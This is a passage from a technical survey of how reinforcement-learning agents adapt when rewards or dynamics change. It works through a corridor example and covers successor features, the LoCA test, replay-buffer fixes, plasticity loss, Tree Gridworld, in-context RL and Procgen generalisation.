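An agent's response to the change depends on whether it recomputes its evaluations or relies on stored ones. The policy and the Q-values both store conclusions from when the left exit gave 4. A Q-learner with a replay memory can behave like the planner, using its recorded steps in place of an explicit model. When it replays an old step from cell 2 to cell 1, it computes a new target from its current estimate for cell 1, which gives 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. If the memory contains every step in the corridor and no outdated record of the left exit, enough replay will update the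 values in every cell to reflect the new reward.

### Outcome devaluation

Psychologists had used the same kind of test on animals long before. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for food pellets. Then, away from the lever, they made some of the rats ill after eating the pellets, so that these rats learned to avoid them. Back at the lever, these rats pressed it less than those that had not learned to avoid the pellets.

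The lever delivered no food during this final test, so the rats could not learn there that pressing it now led to something unpleasant. They must have combined what they knew about the lever with what they had since learned about the pellets, much as the planner combines its map of the corridor with the new reward. Adams reported a year later that rats with much longer training kept pressing after the devaluation. Psychologists call this a habit, and it could come from either a stored policy or stored action values, since both would keep the rat pressing. Outcome devaluation can therefore distinguish stored from recomputed evaluation, but not policies from value functions.

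### The successor representation

An agent can also store part of an evaluation and recompute the rest. Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, showed how an agent can learn a successor representation, which describes each state by the states likely to follow it. The agent learns these predictions by bootstrapping, as it would learn values. It then computes a state's value by multiplying the predicted visits to each later state by the reward there and adding the results.

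Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea from visits to any features that determine the reward. In the corridor, two features are enough: leaving by the left exit and leaving by the right exit. For each action in each cell, the agent stores ψ_left and ψ_right, the discounted number of times it expects to use each exit if it takes that action and then follows a fixed policy. It stores the rewards at the exits separately, as weights w_left and w_right. Its action values are

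Q(s, a) = ψ_left(s, a) w_left + ψ_right(s, a) w_right

Under the old policy of always going left, going left from cell 5 has ψ_left = 0.9⁴ = 0.656 and ψ_right = 0. With the old reward of 4, this gives the earlier value of 2.624. After one visit to cell 1, the agent can set w_left to 1, which lowers the value of going left from cell 5 to 0.656 before the agent returns there. Going right is still worth 2, so the agent switches to going right at cell 5.

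It doesn't switch in cells 2, 3 and 4, because its predictions are based on following the old policy after the first step. If it goes right from cell 4, the old policy turns it round in cell 5 and takes it to the left exit, so the stored prediction for that step doesn't include the right exit. The table gives each agent's values for going left and right after the change.

| Cell | Q-learner: left, right | Successor features of "always go left": left, right | Planner: left, right |
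|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.6, 2.916 | 0.9, 0.729 | 0.9, 1.458 |
| 3 | 3.24, 2.624 | 0.81, 0.656 | 1.312, 1.62 |
| 4 | 2.916, 2.362 | 0.729, 0.590 | 1.458, 1.8 |
| 5 | 2.624, 2 | 0.656, 2 | 1.62, 2 |

Barreto and colleagues address this by storing several policies. Suppose the agent has also learned to go right, perhaps because an earlier task gave more reward there, and has kept the successor features of that policy. It can now evaluate each action twice, once for each policy it might follow afterwards, and take the action with the highest of these values. They call this generalised policy improvement. In the corridor, it gives exactly the same values as the planner, and the agent goes right in all four cells.

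Barreto and colleagues proved that the resulting policy is at least as good as every stored policy if the stored values are exact. If the values can be wrong by up to ε, the resulting policy could be worse than a stored one by up to 2ε/(1 − γ). With a discount of 0.9 this is 20ε, so errors of 0.05 could lead to a shortfall of as much as 1, half the reward at the right exit. In their experiments, the method did better than the alternatives on a series of navigation tasks and a simulated robot arm. The theorem does not guarantee the best policy for a new reward, though. If no stored policy goes near a newly valuable place, the agent may have no prediction that leads there.

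The predictions also depend on the dynamics. *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Lehnert et al., 2017) points out that the order in which states follow each other depends on both the current policy and the transition dynamics. Suppose the left exit still gives 4, but the passage from cell 2 to cell 1 closes, and the agent discovers this in cell 2. A planner can update that one transition in its model and will then go right from every cell that still offers a choice. An agent using successor features will walk into the dead end, because its features for cells 3, 4 and 5 still predict that going left leads to the exit. Storing "go right" as a second policy does not help, because the agent chooses the action with the highest value under either policy, and the highest values are the outdated ones.

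Researchers can use this difference between reward changes and dynamics changes to test whether people use successor representations. In 2017, Ida Momennejad and colleagues had people learn sequences of states that led to larger or smaller rewards. The participants then saw only the later parts of the sequences, where the experimenters had changed either the rewards or which state followed which. Finally, the participants chose between the original starting points. A pure planner should adjust equally well to both changes, while an agent that relies only on a stored successor representation should adjust only to the new rewards. The participants adjusted to both changes, but better to new rewards than to new transitions. The researchers concluded that people probably combine a successor representation with some model-based computation.

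### The LoCA test

The corridor test is a small version of an experiment by van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020) in *The LoCA Regret* (LoCA stands for Local Change Adaptation). The idea came from neuroscience, in particular from a two-step choice task that Nathaniel Daw and colleagues had used to study planning in humans. The experiment is meant to measure planning separately from other things that make an agent learn quickly, such as a good representation of its observations.

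The environment has two places where an episode can end, T1 and T2. Training has three phases:

1. T1 gives a reward of 4 and T2 gives 2, and the agent trains everywhere until its learning has converged.
2. T1 gives 1 instead of 4, and the agent trains only in a small zone around T1 that it cannot leave.
3. The rewards stay the same as in phase 2, and the agent again trains everywhere.

An agent that spreads the new reward through its whole model should already head for T2 at the start of phase 3. van Seijen and colleagues regularly stopped training during this phase and recorded how often the agent reached T2 from a starting area in the middle. They added up the failures over the phase and called the total the LoCA regret. A regret of 10,000 is equivalent to 10,000 training steps of complete failure. They first ran the test in a grid of 25 by 4 cells, where each agent kept its estimates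 in a table.

| Method | How it evaluates actions | LoCA regret |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Stored action values | 39,520 |
| Sarsa(λ) | Stored action values, with new rewards passed back along recent steps | 14,920 |
| One-step model, full planning | Recomputes the values of all states | 0 |
| One-step model, limited planning | Recomputes the value of the current state only | 1,720 |
| Five-step model | Uses predictions of where the agent's own policy will have taken it | 34,770 |

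The full planner's regret stayed at 0 when van Seijen and colleagues made it learn its model ten times more slowly, or added irrelevant information that made the state space five times larger. The five-step model learned the task from scratch faster than a one-step model, with a regret of 34,510 against 42,980. After the reward change, however, the five-step model's earlier training did not help. How fast an agent learns a single task is therefore a poor guide to how well it will adapt.

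Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) improved the test in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* by measuring performance during phase 2 itself. They count a method as adaptive if its average return from starting points across the whole environment is close to the best possible in both phases 1 and 2. They use phase 3 to check that the method can learn the new task at all.

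One experiment compared Sarsa(λ) with three model-based methods in a grid where a quarter of the moves went in a random direction. Two of these methods, mb-1-r and mb-1-c, learn a model that predicts one step ahead and update one state's value at a time. mb-1-r picks that state at random, while mb-1-c always updates the current state. The third method, mb-2-r, also updates random states, but its model predicts two steps ahead. All three model-based methods learned equally well in phase 1, but only mb-1-r adapted in phase 2.

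Sarsa(λ) also failed to adapt, but it earned more than mb-1-c and mb-2-r because it kept walking to T1 and collecting the reward of 1. The two model-based methods mostly moved back and forth and collected nothing.

The corridor shows how a correct model can lead to this. After its visits to cell 1, mb-1-c has the correct reward for the left exit and the correct value for cell 1, but it still has the old values for the other cells. In cell 2 it looks one step ahead and compares 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for left with 0.9 × 3.24 = 2.916 for right, so it goes right. In cell 3 it compares 0.9 × 3.6 = 3.24 for left with 2.624 for right, so it goes back to cell 2. It will move between these two cells forever, which shows that updating part of an evaluation can be worse than updating none of it.

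mb-2-r fails for a different reason. Its model takes only the first of the two actions as input, so its prediction depends on what the agent usually did next during training, just as the successor features of "always go left" depend on that policy. After phase 1 in the corridor, the model would predict that going right from cell 4 leads back to cell 4, because the old policy always turned round in cell 5.

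### MuZero, PlaNet and DreamerV2

Large neural-network agents with learned models also did badly on these tests. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, learns a model and uses it to search through possible action sequences before each move. van Seijen and colleagues tested it on a version of Mountain Car, a standard task in which an underpowered car must climb a hill. In its best setting, MuZero had a LoCA regret of 2,240, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa(λ). Its model helped, but a full planner should have had no regret on such a simple task.

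Wan and colleagues suggest that MuZero partly shares the problem of mb-1-c. MuZero searches only a few steps ahead and then relies on a learned value function. It trains this function on targets that it computed and stored when it visited each state. During phase 2 it visits only the zone around T1, so the stored targets for all other states don't change. Replaying old experience doesn't help, because MuZero reuses the old targets stored with it.

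Wan and colleagues then tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, which both learn a model from images. PlaNet uses its model to search for a good sequence of actions each time it acts. DreamerV2 uses its model to generate simulated runs, trains an actor and a critic on them, and chooses actions with the actor. The task was to move a two-jointed arm to one of two targets. Neither agent adapted in phase 2, this time because of flaws in their models.

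Both agents train their models on a large replay buffer. When Wan and colleagues left the buffer alone, old records of the reward of 4 stayed in it and the agents overestimated the reward at T1. When they emptied the buffer at the start of phase 2 and refilled it with random behaviour, DreamerV2 learned the correct reward at T1, but its reward predictions elsewhere became completely wrong. A neural network trained only on data from one region tends to lose what it learned about others, which is known as catastrophic forgetting.

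In the corridor, a planner can go the wrong way even when most of its data is up to date. If a share p of the records of the left exit still show a reward of 4 and the rest show 1, a model fitted to all of them will predict a reward of 1 + 3p. A planner using this model will go right from cell 5 if p is below about 68%, but from all four cells only if p is below about 21%.

Wan and colleagues got one method to adapt without a table. It represented each state by a few features out of a large set, so that learning about one state affected few others. It planned from states the agent had recently visited. When they replaced this representation with a neural network, the method no longer adapted well with any buffer size they tried.

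### Discarding the right data

An ordinary replay buffer discards its oldest records when it is full. The next repair, introduced in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023), discards the oldest records only from the neighbourhood of each new one. New records from T1 then replace old records from T1, and the records from T2 remain. To decide which states are neighbours, the method uses a separate network trained to give similar descriptions to states one action apart.

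With this buffer, PlaNet, DreamerV2 and a simpler agent called deep Dyna-Q all came close to the best possible return in phase 2. DreamerV2 correctly predicted a reward of about 1 at T1. With a large ordinary buffer it predicted about 2.5, and a planner using that estimate in the corridor would go right only from cell 5. The new buffer was also much smaller, holding about 30,000 records at the end on Mountain Car, compared with 4.5 million in the best ordinary buffer.

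DreamerV2's success counts against the simple view that agents adapt if they choose by value and don't if they follow a policy. DreamerV2 follows a learned policy, yet it changed its behaviour in places it had not revisited, because it had trained that policy on new evaluations from a corrected model. The Q-learner in the corridor chooses by value and does not adapt.

Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024), in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, made agents adapt faster by dividing the model as well as the data. Their agent groups states by reward, which in these tasks gives one group for T1, one for T2 and one for everything else. When a reward does not fit the agent's past experience, the agent deletes the old data for that group and retrains only the part of the model that predicts rewards there. The simplest version keeps a complete model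 for each group and needed three times as much memory and computing time as an ordinary agent. A version with one shared model and separate reward predictors needed about as much as the ordinary agent.

These repairs are closely matched to the test. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues considered only changes of reward, in tasks that are easy to explore. In the task with the two-jointed arm, a goal is on average only about 25 actions away, and they expect more distant goals to require better planning. They also warn that if the dynamics change, the distances between states can change too, so the agent would have to keep relearning which states are neighbours. Alver and colleagues' method depends on rewards dividing the environment into a few clear regions. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) also treats LoCA as a narrow test, and concludes from the LoCA results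 that having a model and planning with it is not enough for an agent to revise outdated predictions while keeping those that still hold.

### Changes in dynamics

There is less evidence on changed dynamics. Alver and colleagues added a version of LoCA in which the zone around T1 also becomes slippery in phase 2, so that actions there fail with a probability of 0.2. Their agents adapted in this version too, but it is a weak test of learning new dynamics because the agent cannot slip out of the zone, and T2 is the better goal from outside the zone whether or not the zone is slippery. The agent with a shared model did well even though it froze everything except one reward predictor in phase 2, so it could not have learned about the slipping.

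Yang (2026) ran a harder test in *Changepoint-Aware World Models*. He trained DreamerV3, the successor to DreamerV2, to make a simulated two-legged body walk, then either doubled gravity or halved the strength of the body's motors. Unlike in LoCA, the agent could gather new experience throughout the changed environment. Yang compared three ways of continuing: training as before with the full buffer, cutting the buffer from about 150,000 records to the latest 10,000, and restarting the part of the model that predicts dynamics and rewards.

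With the full buffer, the agent hardly recovered. Between 30,000 and 90,000 frames after the change, its average return was 256 under doubled gravity and 173 with weak motors. Cutting the buffer raised these figures to 459 and 467. Restarting part of the model did almost as well in the end, with 441 and 440, but under doubled gravity the return was much lower at first because the agent had to relearn the dynamics from scratch.

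Discarding old data was harmful when the change was smaller. After gravity rose by half, the agent with the full buffer returned to about 900, roughly its level before the change, while the agent with the reduced buffer levelled off at about 716. Yang's results come from one task and three runs that all started from the same trained agent, so the figures may not carry over to other tasks. But they are consistent with the failure of DreamerV2 after Wan and colleagues emptied its buffer. Doubling gravity makes nearly every record of movement wrong, whereas a new reward at T1 leaves all records outside a small zone correct. An agent needs to discard old data in proportion to how much has changed, and it usually has to work out that amount itself.

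A model's prediction errors can at least show that something has changed. *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025) describes experiments where a fully trained DreamerV3 agent keeps walking while gravity suddenly increases by 50%. Before the change, its model's predictions closely matched the measurements. Afterwards, the experimenters could look for the change in the prediction errors, although some quantities, such as the position of the right foot, showed no clear effect. In Yang's experiments, a detector that monitored the model's errors during training responded 200 to 1,000 frames after gravity doubled and gave no false alarms beforehand in three runs.

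A frozen DreamerV3 agent does not act on such errors, because its actor chooses actions without using the model to compare the options. An operator could use the errors as a warning, but the agent's behaviour would improve only if someone resumed its training or its policy had already learned to respond to the new conditions.

### Giving the agent a new reward function

A frozen agent can adapt to a new reward if the reward is one of its inputs. Behavioural foundation models work this way. Such a model learns a family of policies before anyone has chosen a task, and a vector z selects which policy the agent follows. *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) uses such models that also hold successor features for each policy. Given a new reward function, the agent applies it to a sample of states and uses the results to compute the vector z that should suit the new task. It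 can then act at once, without changing its learned parameters.

If such a model had learned both "always go left" and "go right wherever possible" in the corridor, it could switch after receiving the new rewards of 1 and 2, without visiting either exit. This is easier than LoCA, where the agent is not told that the task has changed and has to find the new reward through its own experience. If the sample contained only the left exit, the agent would not know what the right exit now gives.

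The first vector chosen may not be the best, so the paper adds a short period of learning. One of its two methods tries nearby vectors by following their policies for a limited number of steps, and shifts its choice towards those that earn more. The policies and successor features stay frozen, so they still reflect the dynamics of the training environment. In the corridor with the closed passage, a frozen model given the correct rewards of 4 and 2 would therefore still select "always go left".

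## When the environment changes faster than the agent learns

In most of the tests so far, the agent either stopped learning after the change or could revisit only a small part of its environment. An agent that keeps learning throughout its environment will usually adapt eventually, but if the environment changes again before the agent has caught up, it will spend much of its time acting on conditions that no longer hold.

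Suppose the reward at the left exit has again fallen from 4 to 1, but the agents can now visit every cell. The policy-based agent goes left with probability p = 0.99 in each of cells 2 to 5. In cell 5, going right gives 2 and going left is worth about 0.656, so the policy gradient increases the probability of going right. However, the gradient is proportional to p(1 − p), which is only 0.0099 for this agent, compared with 0.25 for an agent at p = 0.5, so the gradient is about 25 times smaller.

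Nearly all of this gradient comes from the roughly one visit in a hundred when the agent goes right, which lowers h_left by about 1.3 times the learning rate. When the agent goes left, its return is close to what an accurate critic predicts, and h_left falls by only about 0.00013 times the learning rate.

We can work out how long the agent takes to become as likely to go right as left. Let d be the initial difference between its two preferences, D the difference in value between the two actions, and α the learning rate. As long as behaviour in the other cells hardly changes, an agent that follows the average gradient needs about

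(2d + exp(d) − exp(−d)) / (2αD)

visits to cell 5. The table uses α = 0.1 and D = 1.344.

| Initial probability of going left | Visits to cell 5 before left and right are equally likely |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 49 |
| 0.99 | 402 |
| 0.999 | 3,768 |

An agent at 0.999 does only slightly better than one at 0.99 while the rewards stay the same, but it needs more than nine times as long to adapt after they change. If the reward at the left exit returned to 4 within 400 visits, an agent that began at 0.99 would still be going left more than half the time.

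The other cells take longer. If the agent steps right from cell 4, it will probably turn round in cell 5, so the gradient in cell 4 favours left until the agent goes right from cell 5 about 11% of the time. PPO's clipping can add to the delay. With ε = 0.2, a sample of going right stops contributing to the gradient once the probability of that action has risen from 0.01 to 0.012. If the probability rises by 20% per batch, it takes about 22 batches to reach 0.5.

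The one-step Q-learner has a different problem. With a learning rate of 1, it needs only one exit from cell 1 and one step from cell 2 to cell 1 to correct its estimate for "left" in cell 2 to 0.9. But its estimate for "right" is still 2.916, so it goes right the next time it reaches cell 2. In cell 3, its estimate for "left" is an outdated 3.24, so it returns to cell 2.

Unlike the planner mb-1-c in the previous section, the Q-learner keeps learning as it wanders, so it gradually lowers its outdated estimates. If it breaks ties by going right, it leaves by the right exit after 20 steps, although the direct route takes four. The Q-learner's 20 steps and the policy's 402 visits depend on different learning rates, so they do not show which family is faster in general.

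The Q-learner recovers without exploring because its outdated estimates are too high. It follows them, receives less reward than they predicted, and corrects them. It can't correct estimates that are too low in this way. If the right exit's reward had instead risen from 2 to 10 while the left exit's stayed at 4, a Q-learner that always took the action with the highest estimate would keep going left and never discover the change. The policy-based agent would still go right from cell 5 once in a hundred visits.

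A planner avoids both delays in the corridor, but its computation can become a bottleneck in a large environment. In *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning*, Papadimitriou and Peng (2023) studied what happens when an algorithm has solved an environment and two transition probabilities then change for one action in one state. Assuming a widely accepted conjecture in complexity theory, they proved that keeping the value estimate up to date takes, in the worst case, time almost proportional to the product of the numbers of states, actions and time steps. Adding a new action is much easier to handle. They suggest that starting again may sometimes be better than updating, but caution that worst-case results rarely establish how hard a problem is in practice.

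### Old data and reduced exploration

PPO collects a new batch of experience for each round of updates and then discards it, so outdated records affect it only briefly. DQN may train on a memory of a million steps. Until new records have replaced the old ones, it overestimates the value of the left exit, as the planner with outdated records did in the previous section.

A smaller memory would shorten this delay but worsen catastrophic forgetting. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues point out the reason, which is that late in training most new records come from the route the agent currently prefers. PPO has the same risk because it keeps no old experience.

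Designers often reduce exploration during training. A DQN agent typically starts by acting at random and ends by doing so only a few percent of the time. Wan and colleagues note that a method that also lowers its learning rate may fail to adapt to any change in reward, even if it revisits the whole environment. In a policy-based agent, exploration falls without any schedule, because the differences between its action preferences keep growing. An entropy bonus can stop this. At a temperature of 0.5, the agent in cell 5 would have gone left with probability 0.78 under the old rewards, so it would have noticed the change much sooner. But it would also have taken the worse action on more than a fifth of its visits before the rewards changed.

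### Loss of plasticity

A neural network can also become worse at learning. The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines plasticity as a network's ability to adapt quickly to new targets. Losing plasticity makes it harder for a network to learn its current task, whereas catastrophic forgetting is the loss of what it learned earlier.

A value network's targets change even in a fixed environment, because the values change whenever the policy improves. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection* (2023) illustrates this with the Atari game Up'n Down. The researchers trained an agent for 200 million frames, saved its policy every 10 million, and then trained a network to predict the returns of each saved policy in turn. The example shows how a network can become worse at fitting new targets even when exploration is not involved.

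In *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested this in value-based agents. They trained Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, on a repeating cycle of five or ten Atari games, usually with 20 million frames per visit. Rainbow did fairly well on its first visit to each game. On later visits to most games it learned more slowly and reached lower scores, and in some cases it eventually stopped improving. An agent that started from scratch on every visit would have done better. The performance of ordinary DQN also declined.

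Old data cannot be the main reason, since the replay memory held only a million frames and would have lost all records of the previous game early in each visit. Abbas and colleagues examined the network during visits to the game Alien and found that its weights changed less each time, even though the prediction error stayed large. Fewer of the network's units were active on each visit, and the gradients shrank. These units output zero whenever their input is negative, and a unit that outputs zero passes no gradient to its incoming weights.

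The results varied with the kind of change. When the agent cycled through different modes of a single game, it got worse at Breakout, relearned Freeway faster each time it returned to a mode, and mostly kept its performance in Space Invaders. Each experiment had only five runs because some took 50 days, so Abbas and colleagues present the results as evidence that agents can fail in this way, not that they always will.

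Policy-based agents can also lose plasticity. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained PPO to make a simulated four-legged "ant" walk and changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps. PPO did well until the first change and then became worse and worse. This decline does not require a changing environment. In a second experiment with constant friction, performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the ant failed in every episode.

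Most of the network's units had become inactive, as in Rainbow. Dohare and colleagues largely prevented the decline by combining L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, with their method, continual backpropagation, which keeps resetting a small share of little-used units to random values.

More recent work suggests that exploration was an important part of the problem. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the ant experiment and recorded how much the agent explored. For tasks like this one, PPO usually draws each action a from a normal distribution. The network supplies the mean μ, and a separate parameter σ sets the spread. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to the mean is

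(a − μ) / σ²

The distance between a and μ is typically about σ, so the gradient is about 1/σ in size and grows as the agent explores less, whereas the softmax policy's gradient in the corridor shrinks. The curvature of the objective grows even faster, as 1/σ², so a fixed learning rate eventually becomes too large and the updates overshoot.

In the repeated experiment, PPO's σ collapsed along with its reward, while the successful remedies kept σ higher. Grieco and colleagues then made standard PPO, without a penalty on its weights, follow the values of σ from a run with L2 regularisation. It performed about as well as that run. They also tried lowering the learning rate as σ fell. This kept updates stable and prevented the collapse, but the agent still did not adapt to new friction. Its reward stayed slightly above 2,000, compared with about 4,000 for the other methods.

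They found a similar effect with a robot arm trained to reach target positions. They locked its first joint and continued training in simulation, with or without first resetting σ to its initial value. With the reset, the arm had learned to manage without the joint after 100 iterations. On the real robot, the policy trained with the reset scored 0.045 on average, while those trained without the reset scored about −0.01.

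Grieco and colleagues argue that σ fully explains why the earlier remedies work, and their experiment supports this for the ant. But σ cannot be the whole explanation for loss of plasticity, because *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Juliani and Ash, 2024) found the problem throughout a set of tasks with discrete actions, where the policy has no σ. Several remedies developed for other settings failed on these tasks, and some did worse than no remedy, but a class of methods that Juliani and Ash call "regenerative" worked consistently. For value-based agents, the shrinking gradients that Abbas and colleagues measured remain a likely cause. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) gives a theoretical account in which fading gradients are one of two causes, and proposes a method for keeping them at a useful size.

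In an actor-critic agent, the critic may limit adaptation more than the actor does. *Revisiting Plasticity in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested this with plasticity injection, which adds fresh trainable parameters to a network without changing its current outputs. The researchers applied it separately to the actor and the critic of agents that learned from images, and concluded that the critic's loss of plasticity was the main thing slowing training. Such an agent can therefore adapt slowly even if its policy network can still learn, because the critic trains the policy with outdated evaluations.

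### Deforestation in Tree Gridworld

An agent can also cause the change that it fails to keep up with. Shah and colleagues demonstrated this in Tree Gridworld, a grid of 10 by 10 cells that starts with ten trees. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each tree it chops down. If fewer than ten trees remain, the probability that a new one appears in a given step is

r = max( r_min, 0.3 × log(1 + n) / log(11) )

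where n is the number of trees left. With nine trees this probability is about 0.29, and with one tree it is about 0.09. With none it is r_min, which Shah and colleagues set to one in a million. An agent that keeps about nine trees standing could therefore chop up to ten trees every 35 steps indefinitely. An agent that clears the grid gets ten trees once and then has to wait a million steps, on average, for the next.

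The agent learned continually with V-MPO, an actor-critic method, in 256 copies of the grid at once, with no episodes or resets. At first it moved at random and rarely chopped a tree, so most grids stayed full. As it became better at chopping, its reward rose. It then chopped even when only one to three trees were left, and most grids ended up with no trees.

A long period of almost no reward followed. Eventually the agent learned to leave the last few trees alone, and the trees began to recover. By the end, it rarely chopped when there were six trees or fewer and chopped readily when there were seven or more, and there were usually six to nine trees. Runs with other random seeds followed the same pattern.

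Until the trees ran out, all of the agent's experience had favoured faster chopping. It had been too unskilled to do lasting damage, so it had little evidence about what would happen if it chopped every tree it could reach. Shah and colleagues treat all of the agent's past experience as training data and the present moment as a new test. On this view, continual learning does not remove the gap between training and use, because the agent's growing skill keeps leading it into new situations.

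Continual learning can correct the resulting mistakes only if the environment allows recovery. When Shah and colleagues set r_min to zero, the agent still destroyed all the trees, and they never came back. After that, no action could lead to a reward, so further learning would not have helped.

The experiment does not compare policy-based and value-based methods. A value-based agent could have kept learning from records of a full forest in its replay memory after the trees were gone. But before the deforestation, those records would also have shown mainly that chopping trees brings reward.

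### Adapting with fixed parameters

If parameter updates are too slow, an agent can adapt through memory instead. Suppose we train a policy with memory in many corridors, where the larger reward is sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. The agent visits each corridor for several episodes and keeps its memory from one episode to the next. The best policy is to try the exits early and then return to the better one. After training, we can freeze the parameters, and the agent will still find the better exit in a new corridor.

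In 2016 Yan Duan and colleagues built an agent of this kind using a method they called RL². At each step, a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next, received the latest observation, action and reward. A policy-based method slowly trained the network's weights across many tasks, and within each new task the agent learned quickly through changes in its internal state. In 2023 DeepMind applied the idea on a much larger scale with AdA, an agent trained on a vast range of simulated 3D tasks. With its weights frozen, AdA could solve many new tasks after a few attempts, about as quickly as human players.

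Researchers now call this in-context reinforcement learning. In 2025, Kefan Song and colleagues showed that language models can do something similar without special training. They gave a model its earlier answers to a problem, with a numerical reward for each, and its later answers improved.

In *Reward as Observation*, Byrd, Blevins and colleagues (2026) took the idea to an extreme with a policy that receives only its past rewards and actions. If the agent is rewarded for being near a target, it can keep going while the reward rises and turn round when it falls. They trained the policy using PPO and additional guidance from an expert that could observe its surroundings. On three simple tasks, it earned 66% to 95% of the reward earned by an agent with full information. In a car-racing game, it could still drive when the researchers replaced the flat view from above with a 3D view, because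 it saw neither.

This approach works only if the reward is available after training and gives useful information at almost every step. Byrd and colleagues also kept the dynamics the same. The approach became much less effective as the task became more complex. When the agent had to reach a point, the reward fell from about 99% of the maximum in one dimension to 57% in six.

Even an agent that observes its rewards may not use them to change its behaviour. The sphere-visiting agent of Shah and colleagues, from the first section, had a memory and observed its past reward. During training, a partner sometimes showed it the correct order for visiting the spheres, then disappeared at a random point. The agent learned to follow the partner and remember the order.

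Shah and colleagues then paired the trained agent with a partner that always went to a wrong sphere next. The agent kept following it, received one penalty after another, and did far worse than an agent that acted at random. The trained agent had all the information it needed to notice the problem. It still moved skilfully around obstacles, so this was not a general breakdown.

This probably happened because the agent's training partners always knew the right order, so it never had a reason to learn that penalties can mean it should stop following. Similarly, if every training corridor had the larger reward on the left, a policy with memory could earn the maximum by always going left, and training would not teach it to compare the exits. The researchers who built the sphere-visiting agent suggested training it with a wider range of partners so that it would learn when to follow.

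### Inheriting evaluations instead of behaviour

In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (1991), David Ackley and Michael Littman combined fast learning with a slower process, evolution. They simulated a population of agents in a world with plants to eat and predators to avoid. Agents that found enough food and survived could reproduce.

Each agent had two small neural networks. The evaluation network took in what the agent perceived and output a single number for how good the situation was. The agent inherited this network, which stayed fixed for life. The action network chose what to do. The agent inherited its initial weights, and learning then changed them, making an action more likely in similar situations if the evaluation rose after it and less likely if the evaluation fell. Offspring inherited their parents' genes but not what their parents had learned.

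Evolution, rather than a designer, shaped how the agents evaluated situations, because agents that learned from poor evaluations tended to die early. Populations that both evolved and learned survived longer than those that only learned, which in turn did better than those that only evolved. Ackley and Littman suggested that good evaluations are easier to find than good behaviour. An agent needs only a simple rule to rate plants as good, but reaching a plant requires the right movement in many different situations.

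An inherited evaluation is more useful than an inherited policy when the thing it values moves with the reward. Suppose a sign in the corridor marks the exit with the larger reward, and someone moves both the sign and the reward to the other end. An agent that inherited "go left" will now go the wrong way, but an agent that inherited "being near the sign is good" can learn to go right within its lifetime. If the reward moves and the sign stays, the second agent will learn to go to the wrong exit, and further learning will only make it better at getting there, because its evaluation can improve only over generations.

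Over many generations, inherited behaviour can also replace learned behaviour. In a long-lived population that Ackley and Littman examined, natural selection at first mainly preserved the genes for evaluating plants, and later mainly the genes for acting on them, as agents came to approach plants from birth. This is the Baldwin effect, in which behaviour that earlier generations had to learn gradually becomes innate.

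The experiment suggests that passing on evaluations is useful when what is good for an agent changes more slowly than the best way to get it. It is not evidence that value-based agents adapt faster than policy-based ones, because a Q-learner's value function, unlike the evaluation network, keeps changing as the agent receives rewards.

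## Performance in environments never seen in training

A designer may want a frozen agent to cope with places it has never visited, such as a new level of a video game with the same rules and aim. For several years, policy-based agents did clearly better than value-based ones on tests of this kind. Researchers have proposed several explanations, only some of which concern the difference between learning a policy and learning values.

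### Training levels and test levels

Most of these comparisons use Procgen, which Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2019. Each of its 16 games can generate a level from any whole number. The number determines the layout, background, and positions and colours of objects, while the aim stays the same. In the usual test, an agent trains for 25 million steps on levels 1 to 200, and researchers then measure its score on levels from the full range of numbers.

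The generalisation gap is the difference between the training score and the test score. A small gap does not make an agent good, since an agent that acts at random has no gap (Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu, 2023, *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*). The test score is therefore the better measure of skill. It does not measure goals, since the coin-fetching agent from the first section also ran capably through new levels.

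The strongest Procgen agents of 2021 were variants of PPO, which trains a critic to estimate values alongside its policy. The policy-based and value-based agents compared here therefore both learn values, and they differ in whether they choose actions with a policy or a Q-function.

### Details that predict return but do not affect the best action

*Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) starts with two levels of the game Ninja. Both open with the same arrangement of character, bombs and platform, and the agent should go right in both. A PPO agent takes 24 steps to finish the level with a black background and 50 to finish the one with a blue background. The only reward is 10 at the end, so with a discount factor of 0.99, the opening position is worth about 7.9 in the shorter level and 6.1 in the longer one.

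The agent cannot see the far end of the level, so to predict value accurately, a network has to recognise the level, for example by its background. If the policy shares layers with the critic, it also receives the features that identify backgrounds, and a new background can then disrupt its choice of action.

Raileanu and Fergus trained PPO agents on 200 to 10,000 levels. Agents trained on more levels scored higher on new levels but predicted values less accurately. This fits the explanation, although the number of levels could have caused the two effects separately.

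Raileanu and Fergus tested this more directly by changing the network. Training the policy and the critic in separate networks works badly by itself, because the policy gradient alone is too noisy for a network to learn useful features from images. They therefore also trained the policy network to predict advantages. An advantage compares actions within a state, so it depends much less on the length of the level. On a scale where ordinary PPO scores 100, their agent, DAAC, scored 131 on the training levels and 162 on new ones.

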